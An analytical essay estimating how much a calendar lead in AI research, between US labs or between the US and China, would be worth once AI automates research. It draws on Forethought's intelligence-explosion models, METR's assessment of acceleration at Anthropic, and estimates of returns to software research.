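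It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap on the general index has grown slightly. UK AISI found a shrinking gap in cyber, where open models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026. These changes are about as large as the differences between methods, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

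The open-weight estimates also don't independently confirm the Chinese ones, because the leading open-weight models (GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek) are all Chinese, so both comparisons mostly measure the same few models.

### What the estimates miss

Unreleased models are the hardest problem. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Epoch also warns that closed companies don't always release their best models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. The size of the error depends on how much longer the leader waits to release its model than the follower does. If a US company waits four months and a Chinese company waits one, the true lead is three months longer than the gap between their release dates. When two US companies both hold models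 back, the gap between release dates could be longer or shorter than the true lead.

Outsiders have little hope of correcting for this, even with good access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from inside the company. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This is reasonable for a leader to do, but it means public estimates leave out the information most relevant to a research lead.

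Saturation also makes the gap look smaller, because a benchmark can't separate good models once they all get nearly everything right. On one of CAISI's maths tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, with an error of 3.5 points. That test shows no lag, although Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 at writing exploits.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known public tests without making it much better at anything else. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about two months behind the best US models. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that were not public, and found a gap of eight months. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, but it reproduced some of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes it less likely that CAISI ran the model badly.

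*How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Moonshot's own choice of tests was also kind to Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Even a perfect measure of general ability might be the wrong one here. An effective research lead depends on how long after the leader the follower will be able to hand its own research over to AI, and two companies with equal scores on a general index could be months apart on that. Good coding is not enough, because people still make most of the decisions about what to work on. METR's November tests included some of this work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue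 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. A test that even the best models fail can't show who is ahead, so for now there is no good way to measure a lead in research judgement. Coding and machine learning tasks are the nearest substitute.

### The range to use

A sensible range for the lead between the top US companies is zero to three months. Public scores suggest about six weeks, but the range is wider to allow for unreleased models. It's quite possible that the company with the best public model is not the one in the lead. The three-month lead in the earlier examples is at the high end of this range.

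A reasonable estimate of the gap between the United States and China is four to twelve months, with seven or eight as the best single guess. Four months is the smallest gap that Epoch has recorded. Twelve months is the top of the range on private benchmarks, ten months, plus two for unreleased models. The same range is reasonable for the gap between closed and open-weight models, since the trailing projects are mostly the same in both comparisons.

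The conversion rule multiplies any error in these figures. With a multiplier of 10 throughout, a lead of zero to three months becomes zero to two and a half years of progress, and a lead of four to twelve months becomes roughly three to ten years.

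## Estimating how much automation speeds up AI research

The conversion rule also needs a progress multiplier, which is smaller than the increase in research labour. Suppose a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but its research will speed up by far less than that, because researchers have to test their ideas and the company has no more chips for experiments than before. Also, 30 researchers working in parallel will sometimes try the same idea or wait for each other's results.

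### From labour to progress

Forethought uses a standard formula from the economics of growth to allow for both problems:

speed of software progress ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ

L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, and the part in brackets is research effort. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour compared with compute. The number λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling all research effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. (The full model also makes ideas harder to find as software improves, but that affects what happens after the first jump, not the jump itself.)

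Forethought's middle assumptions are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. With 900 times the labour and the same compute, research effort rises by a factor of 900^0.5, or 30. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of 30^0.6, or about 7.7. If the company also had 900 times as much compute for experiments, software progress would be about 59 times as fast.

Forethought gets 15 from the same assumptions, about twice as much, because it applies the penalty for duplication only to the 30 copies and not to their speed. The extra copies make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times as fast, and the extra speed multiplies that by 30^0.5 = 5.5. Exempting speed from the penalty seems reasonable, since a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

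### When compute runs short

The formula has a generous assumption built into it. Each doubling of labour speeds up research by the same percentage, however little compute is left for each researcher. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. In the formula above it is exactly 1. The general version is

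research effort = [α L^ρ + (1−α) C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

with L and C measured as multiples of their present levels. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The compute term stays where it was. So research effort can never rise above (1−α)^(1/ρ), even with unlimited labour. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and effort can at most double.

These are the resulting speeds of software progress, with α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 applied to all effort, and no extra compute:

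| Elasticity (σ) | 90 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9× | 7.7× | no limit |
| 0.9 | 3.3× | 5.3× | 42× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |

An elasticity of 0.9 is hard to distinguish from 1 while labour grows modestly, but the two have very different consequences once AI supplies the labour.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. Labour and compute are substitutes when research compute is left unadjusted, but complements when it is adjusted for the size of the best models at the time. Compute caps the speedup from automation only if they are complements. The adjustment matters because frontier models have grown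 along with the companies' compute. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but if its best model has grown to match, it can run hardly any more experiments at that model's scale.

Four companies over ten years is very little data, and none of them came close to having 900 times as much labour per chip. Whichever version is right for the past decade, applying it to full automation is a long extrapolation.

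Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond about a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, according to Forethought's description of their view. Another version of the objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and coding and four for running experiments. AI that does the thinking and coding 30 times as fast shortens the project to 4.2 weeks, a speed-up of 2.4. Even if AI did that part instantly, the experiments would still take four weeks, limiting the speed-up to 2.5.

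The usual reply is that researchers with almost unlimited labour would experiment differently. They could test more ideas at small scale, catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and think much harder about which run to do next. If this cut the four weeks of experiments to two, the project would take 2.2 weeks and the speed-up would be about 4.5. Forethought also points out that experiments hold back some kinds of work much less than others. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, need far less compute.

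Some historical evidence also supports the reply. Models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run hasn't risen much, yet progress has continued. But the companies were hiring quickly and had plenty of compute for smaller experiments, so this doesn't show what would happen if labour rose 900-fold overnight while the supply of chips stayed the same.

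Both sides accept that compute matters, but they disagree about how much less of it researchers could need if they worked more cleverly. Nobody has yet been able to test this.

### Forethought's range of 2 to 32

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, has the most detailed published estimate of the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

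"Full automation" is too vague a basis for estimating a speed-up, because it could mean replacing each person with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume the company described at the start of this section, which has 30 AI systems per researcher, each as capable as the person it replaces and 30 times as fast. They then estimate the speed-up in several ways.

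The most direct method used a survey of five researchers, who were given this definition. Their estimates of the overall speed-up in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software, so it doubles this to 10 for software alone. The researchers also estimated the speed-up from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. Combined, these estimates gave a geometric mean of 14 for AI progress, or 28 for software.

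Another approach was to ask how researchers would cope with less compute, because each automated researcher will have only a small share of the company's chips. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With a few other assumptions, this leads to a speed-up of 21 times. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If every further tenfold cut also slows progress by 40%, a researcher with a 900th of the compute works at about 22% of the old pace. Nine hundred times as many researchers would then do about 200 times as much work, and a λ of 0.6 reduces that to a speed-up of about 24 times. These answers imply that compute matters much less than Forethought's α of 0.5 does. They are also about a 90% cut in compute, and the estimate extrapolates from them to a 99.9% cut.

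Davidson and Houlden also use a thought experiment that Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland had explored. In it, an AI company has a thirtieth as many researchers, and each of them thinks 30 times more slowly. A company with 900 researchers would have 30, each taking a month to do a day's work. If progress would then become extremely slow, labour must matter a lot, and having far more of it should help a lot too. Davidson and Houlden conclude from this that the multiplier would be big, but they don't derive a specific number.

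The thought experiment is weaker than it looks. Even if the shrunken company would get almost nothing done, the enlarged one might not progress much faster than today. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, cutting labour 900-fold makes progress about 39 times slower, but raising it 900-fold makes progress only 1.5 times faster.

Of the two remaining methods, the formula gave 15. The other, a list of specific gains from *AI 2027*, gave 5 for a somewhat less capable AI and 417 for a much more capable one.

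Most of the methods give a speed-up above 8. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as their median because they expect weaker AI to have already made some of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. Their distribution treats each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so there is a one in four chance that the speed-up is below 4 and the same chance that it is above 16. They assume that software has recently been improving fast enough to double, every three months, the number of equally useful AI systems that the same chips could run. At 8 times the speed, that number would double about every 11 days.

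Critics of the paper say that a formal simulation makes these inputs look more solid than they are. This seems fair, since only five people gave estimates, and their average nearly tripled when the question was broken into parts. The methods also don't independently confirm each other, because most of them rely on asking AI researchers to imagine a situation nobody has been in. Forethought similarly says that its own results depend heavily on guesswork and that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". However, a simulation lets readers replace a guess they disagree with and see what changes, which they can't do with a bare prediction. The range of 2 to 32 is best treated as a summary of informed opinion in 2025.

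### Speed-ups of tasks

Since then, AI has begun to do a large part of the work, so researchers can now try to measure its effect. Most of the striking numbers are for particular tasks. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

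Amdahl's law limits how much of this figure faster coding alone can explain. If coding was half of the job, and every piece of code needed its usual share of planning and analysis, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers may have become, though others at METR disagree with the result. An eightfold rise means that engineers now spend much less effort on the other work for each line of code, or that AI is doing some of that work too. Much of the extra code could also have little value, for example if engineers are testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

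Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff at Anthropic informally report that the company's internal models speed them up by about 12 times. But people are not very good at judging this. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, and afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed developers up, but it no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, partly because many developers don't want to do their tasks without AI. The controlled evidence is therefore weakest for the newer models, which matter most.

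OpenAI's figures for November are success rates, another kind of measure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An agent that succeeds on half of its tasks might save a researcher a lot of time or very little, depending on how long the researcher takes to notice the failures. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much.

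The failures on real research work help explain why. Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% in October 2026. By November the best score had risen to 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

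Newsroom America reports that METR found a similar weakness in philosophy, where models graded arguments less well than people did. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

These weak points take up little of a researcher's time, but a poor choice of direction can waste months of fast coding. As long as people still have to make those choices, a large speed-up in tasks will produce a much smaller speed-up in progress.

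### Speed-ups of progress

The best evidence on the speed of progress itself comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

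This is a speed-up of all AI progress, at least on well-specified tasks. METR measured it with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

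In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of that report was less definite, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In documents released with two later models, Anthropic gave estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

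METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other causes probably mattered in late 2025. If AI's share is 80%, AI alone would have brought the multiplier to about 1.7. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking these judgements.

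### Whether the speed-up settles the dispute about compute

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, reasons that if software and training compute had contributed equally to progress and compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The required speed-up grows after months of fast progress because the easiest improvements are gone, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10 times.

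This is close to the 12 times that staff report, which is slight evidence that both numbers are about right. Cotra means a speed-up of everything a researcher does, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would speed up research less, because some work would be duplicated.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling is evidence against the stronger claims about compute bottlenecks. As the table above shows, with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can make software progress more than 1.5 times as fast. AI progress as a whole would then be at most about 1.3 times as fast, well below METR's central estimate. But an elasticity of 0.8 allows software progress to reach 5.3 times its old pace, so compute could still become a serious limit not far above the present speed. Davidson thinks this was always the most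 plausible version of the objection.

Davidson also raises the possibility that many new algorithms only work, or only become visible, when companies train at a larger scale. Growing compute would then have caused part of the software progress measured so far, and software might improve much more slowly once the stock of chips stopped growing.

Davidson's argument assumes that most of the acceleration came from extra labour. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this changes the result. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but compute for research experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli uses a version of the formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.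 If both inputs grow in proportion, labour provides 55% of the growth in research effort. Applying that to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

The strong bottleneck view could also still be right if researchers had more compute for experiments. If AI had made Anthropic's research labour ten times as productive, and the company had three times as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, software progress would be about 2.5 times as fast even with an elasticity of 0.5, which is within Cotra's range. Unless outsiders know how much compute Anthropic's researchers had, they can't tell whether extra labour pushed progress past the supposed limit or extra compute raised the limit.

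The difference matters for a lead because it affects how much a follower speeds up. If most of the acceleration comes from AI labour, a follower with equally good AI gets most of it too. But a follower with fewer chips will speed up less than the leader did at the same level of AI if nearly half of the acceleration comes from extra compute for experiments.

### The multiplier to use

For Anthropic today, a multiplier of about 2 for all AI progress is a sensible estimate, with METR's 1.3 to 3 as the range. For full automation, there is nothing better than Forethought's range for software progress, although today's evidence makes the bottom of it less likely. If AI progress is already going twice as fast, and half of progress at the old pace came from software, then software progress is already about three times as fast while people still make most of the important decisions. It would be odd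 if automating the rest brought it back down to 2. (On Tadepalli's account, AI's own contribution is still close to 2, so the bottom of the range survives if the company stops adding chips.)

The table converts between software progress and all AI progress as before, with compute still growing at its old rate. It applies the result to the top of the range for the gap between US companies and to one of the best guesses for the gap between the United States and China. It assumes that the leader worked at the stated speed throughout its lead.

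| | Software progress | All AI progress | A lead of 3 months is worth | A lead of 8 months is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in 2026, by METR's estimate | 2.8× | 1.9× | 6 months | 15 months |
| Full automation, low | 2× | 1.5× | 4.5 months | 1 year |
| Full automation, median | 8× | 4.5× | 13.5 months | 3 years |
| Full automation, high | 32× | 16.5× | 4 years | 11 years |

The assumption about speed is demanding for the longer lead, since the leader may have built much of it at a lower multiplier.

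The value of the same calendar lead differs by a factor of 11 between the low and high cases. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from four months to twelve, a factor of three. Measuring the calendar gap between two projects more precisely would therefore help much less than knowing how much research can speed up on a fixed supply of chips.

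## Calculating whether the gap widens or narrows

After full automation, the leader's speed-up multiplier can keep rising or begin to fall, and its effective research lead changes with it.

Suppose the two projects are identical and the follower is one month behind. The follower always works at the speed the leader had a month earlier. So the gap widens if the leader is faster than it was a month ago, stays the same if its speed is unchanged, and narrows if it has slowed down. This is true for any pattern of progress. Predicting which will happen requires a growth law, a formula for how the speed of progress changes as software improves.

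### The growth law

Forethought explains the idea with a hypothetical company whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time.

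Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in theory the company would have infinitely good software after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

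The same comparison can be written in symbols. Let S be the level of software, where doubling S is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. In Forethought's growth law, the speed of improvement is

dS/dt ∝ (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

The part in brackets is research effort, as in the formula for the initial speed-up. L is labour, C is compute for experiments, α is the weight of labour, and λ allows for duplicated work. The new number, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, the same research effort produces half the percentage improvement once software is 16 times better.

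After full automation, AI does all the research, so L grows in proportion to S. The stock of chips is fixed, so C drops out. That leaves

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 + λα − β)

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to S^(λα − β). Better software speeds up progress through λα, because it supplies more labour, and slows it down through β, because the easy ideas are gone. Progress accelerates if λα is larger than β, which is the same as saying that

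r = λα / β

is above 1. This r is the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research labour ever spent on it doubles.

Under the same law, each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so λα is 0.3 and r is 1.2. Progress therefore accelerates mildly, with each doubling taking about 3% less time than the last.

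So r gives the direction of change, but the pace also depends on λα. Forethought's earlier paper left out duplication and the limit on experiments, and in its examples an r of 3 makes each doubling 37% shorter than the last. With λα at 0.3, the same r makes each doubling only 13% shorter.

Papers also define r differently. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines it as λ/β, without α, because its simple model assumes that labour alone drives progress. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent, which is 1 + λ − β in a model with labour alone. The threshold is 1 under all three definitions, but values above or below it aren't comparable between definitions. Forethought's median values give λα/β = 1.2, λ/β = 2.4 and an exponent of 1.05. From here on, r means λα/β.

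### Two projects one month apart

Suppose the leader fully automates its research at month 0 and the follower does so at month 1. The projects are otherwise identical, and for each of them the first doubling of software takes one month. If every doubling takes q times as long as the one before, then after t months the leader has made

n(t) = ln(1 − (1 − q)t) / ln q

doublings (or simply t doublings, if q is 1). The follower has made n(t − 1), and the gap is the difference.

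| Month | Gap with steady doublings | Gap if each takes 1.25 times as long | Gap if each takes 0.8 times as long, with a ceiling at 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| 4.66 | 1 | 0.55 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.53 | 4.8 |
| 5.66 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

If every doubling takes the same time, the leader's software stays twice as good as the follower's. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the gap shrinks to a third of a doubling by month 10, which makes the leader's software about 26% better. If each takes less time than the last, the leader's software is nearly nine times as good at month 4.

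Without a ceiling, the leader in the last column would reach infinitely good software at month 5. No real project can do that, so the example caps both projects at 12 doublings, the best software that the chips can run. The leader reaches this ceiling at month 4.66, when the follower has made only 5.9 doublings, leaving a gap of 6.1 doublings, or about 69-fold. The leader then stops improving while the follower is in its fastest phase, so the gap closes within a month.

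In this column, as in the others, the calendar lead is one month until the leader reaches the ceiling. The height of the ceiling mostly affects how large the gap becomes. If the ceiling were at 20 doublings, the gap would peak at about 8,400-fold instead of 69-fold, but the leader would reach the ceiling only nine days later, and the follower would still catch up a month after that. With the ceiling at 12 doublings, the leader's software is more than 16 times as good as the follower's for only about 26 days.

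The 0.8 in this example is fairly extreme. With λα at Forethought's median of 0.3, each doubling takes at least 0.81 times as long as the last, whatever the value of r. To get 0.8, λα has to be near the top of Forethought's range, at 0.6, and r has to be about 2.2. With Forethought's median values and the same one-month first doubling, the gap would grow from 1 doubling to only about 1.6 in a year.

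The gap can also narrow as a ratio while widening as a difference. In the column where the gap narrows, suppose each project starts with chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers. At month 1 the leader has 2,000 and the follower 1,000. At month 10 the leader has about 49,000 and the follower about 39,000. The ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.26, but the difference has grown from 1,000 researchers to 10,000. Ord makes a similar point about chess programs, whose progress looks steady in Elo points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The calendar lead, by contrast, is the same on every scale.

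### Whether r is above 1

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The best data are for chess. Volunteers improve the chess program Stockfish in public, so Epoch AI could count the tests they ran on proposed changes. It converted each gain in playing strength into an equivalent gain in computing power and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, progress in chess software would slow if chess programs did the research themselves, although the standard error is large enough that r could be slightly above 1.

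Epoch's estimates for four other areas are above 1, but none significantly. For each area, Epoch had a single average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing papers.

| Area of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 |

These areas improve at different rates, and their figures also measure different things. The figure for image recognition tracks the compute needed for training, and the one for reinforcement learning tracks the data needed. Neither tracks the compute needed to run a model, which would have to fall for a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips.

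Forethought also made a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, whose efficiency typically rose 28% a year while the number of people working on them grew about 7%. Its best guess for AI software was 1–4, which it lowered to 0.5–2 to account for a fixed stock of chips.

The later Forethought paper gets its median of 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 for image recognition in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
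|---|---|
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run add to the gain | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger scales | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up more of the good ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are larger than the distance between the final answer and 1, and a good deal of judgement went into each.

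The cut from 4 to 3 is the most doubtful. Labour and compute both grew during past software progress, but only labour grows in a software intelligence explosion. If the extra compute contributed in proportion to its weight in the formula, the measured returns have to be multiplied by α. Forethought's α of 0.5 would cut 4 to 2, and the last two steps would then bring r down to about 0.8. Forethought makes a smaller cut because the number of frontier-scale experiments has hardly grown, which would make past progress a fairly good guide to progress with fixed compute.

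*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the opposite view. It uses growth rates from an AI company and gives compute about two thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to labour roughly threefold, to below 1. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much their progress depends on compute. Such an experiment would provide much better evidence than another reanalysis of the same historical trends.

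The newest estimate is from Tadepalli, who looks at how quickly models have become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. This efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, and the staff of leading AI companies at about 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Because Tadepalli doesn't assume full automation, the model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. This second condition looks easier to meet, with returns of 3.45, though its interval also includes values below 1.

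Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are spread across the published evidence and the data are noisy. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which would lower the figure. Knowing only how fast efficiency is improving at the frontier would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

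In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that the feedback loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5, so it would roughly double research productivity at 9% a point and triple it at 15%. The researchers conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but they think it has been getting stronger.

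The evidence suggests that r is around 1 but doesn't show whether it is above or below. This uncertainty matters less for a lead than it may seem. With λα at 0.3, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last if r is 0.8, and about 3% less time if r is 1.2. After ten doublings, a gap that began at one doubling would be about 0.6 doublings in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The gap changes dramatically only if r is well above 1 and stays there.

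### From doublings to years of progress

A gap in doublings has to be converted before it can be compared with the effective leads in earlier examples. Forethought's conversion uses three numbers: software doubles every three months, half of AI progress comes from software, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. These seem inconsistent at first, because doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain each year from software alone, which is more than the tenfold growth in effective compute.

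The estimates are easier to reconcile because they measure different things. Growing tenfold in a year is 3.3 doublings. If software supplies half of them, training efficiency doubles about every seven months, close to Forethought's own estimate of six. A company can use each doubling to train a more capable model, which Forethought considers about as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Measured in researchers, software therefore doubles every three months.

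At the old pace, then, software doubled four times a year, and this was half of a year's AI progress. If software has to do everything because compute is fixed, a year of AI progress takes eight doublings. (The fit is still only approximate. Eight doublings in researchers are four doublings in training efficiency, or 16-fold, and Forethought counts a tenfold gain as a year.)

The peak gap of 6.1 doublings (69-fold) in the two-project example equals about 18 months of software progress, or nine months of AI progress. Mistaking it for a gap in effective compute would give 22 months.

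### The ceiling

How long acceleration can last depends on how far the first fully automated company's software is from the best possible software. Forethought estimates this distance by comparing AI with people. By one estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to replace all researchers will need about 10^28 to train. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as a person, though the uncertainty ranges from 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

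People are probably far from the limit too. A brain has a huge number of connections but sees relatively little data in a lifetime, and only a small part of that data is useful for AI research. Brains also can't exchange their contents directly, as copies of an AI system might. Forethought guesses that gains like these add another four to ten orders of magnitude. The possible gains it listed came to 14 orders of magnitude at the high end, but it lowered this because some of them may overlap.

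The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at tenfold a year. Forethought acknowledges that this is the weakest number in the model. Epoch found that training a model like GPT-2 became 100 times more efficient over three years, and Forethought knows of no documented gain much larger than that.

Forethought lowers r by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, rather than using a hard stop like the one in the two-project example. If r starts at the median of 1.2, progress begins to slow a sixth of the way to the ceiling. A leader would therefore lose its advantage gradually, starting long before it ran out of improvements.

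### What the simulation implies for a lead

Forethought ran its model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, r, λα and the distance to the ceiling. It estimated how much AI progress fits into a given period with compute held fixed. Under the conversion rule, this is also the size of a lead of that length between identical projects, so a four-month lead peaks at the most progress that fits into any four months.

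| Calendar lead | Chance that it is ever worth 3 years or more | Chance that it is ever worth 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 40% | about 10% |
| 1 year | about 60% | about 20% |

These are the two ends of the range for the gap between the United States and China. They are peak values, and the lead may be worth that much only briefly.

The one-year figures depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up and barely on the growth law or the ceiling, which took up most of the modelling. If progress stayed at a constant pace after full automation, software progress would have to be six times as fast to fit three years of AI progress into one. In Forethought's distribution, the chance of an initial speed-up at least that large is 60%. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require software progress to be 20 times as fast, which has a 17% chance.

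Acceleration matters much more over four months. At a constant speed, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be about 21%, and ten years would be impossible, because it would take a speed-up of 60 and Forethought's range stops at 32. The simulation gives 41% for three years and 12% for ten. Acceleration adds more to the value of a short lead than a long one because it can produce a short burst of very fast progress, while a whole year usually includes slower months as well.

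A single run with the median values shows the usual pattern. Software progress starts out 8 times as fast as before, so software doubles every 11 days. The ceiling is 11 years of AI progress away, which is 88 doublings. The follower is three months behind.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Leader's doublings so far | Gap in doublings | Gap in AI progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
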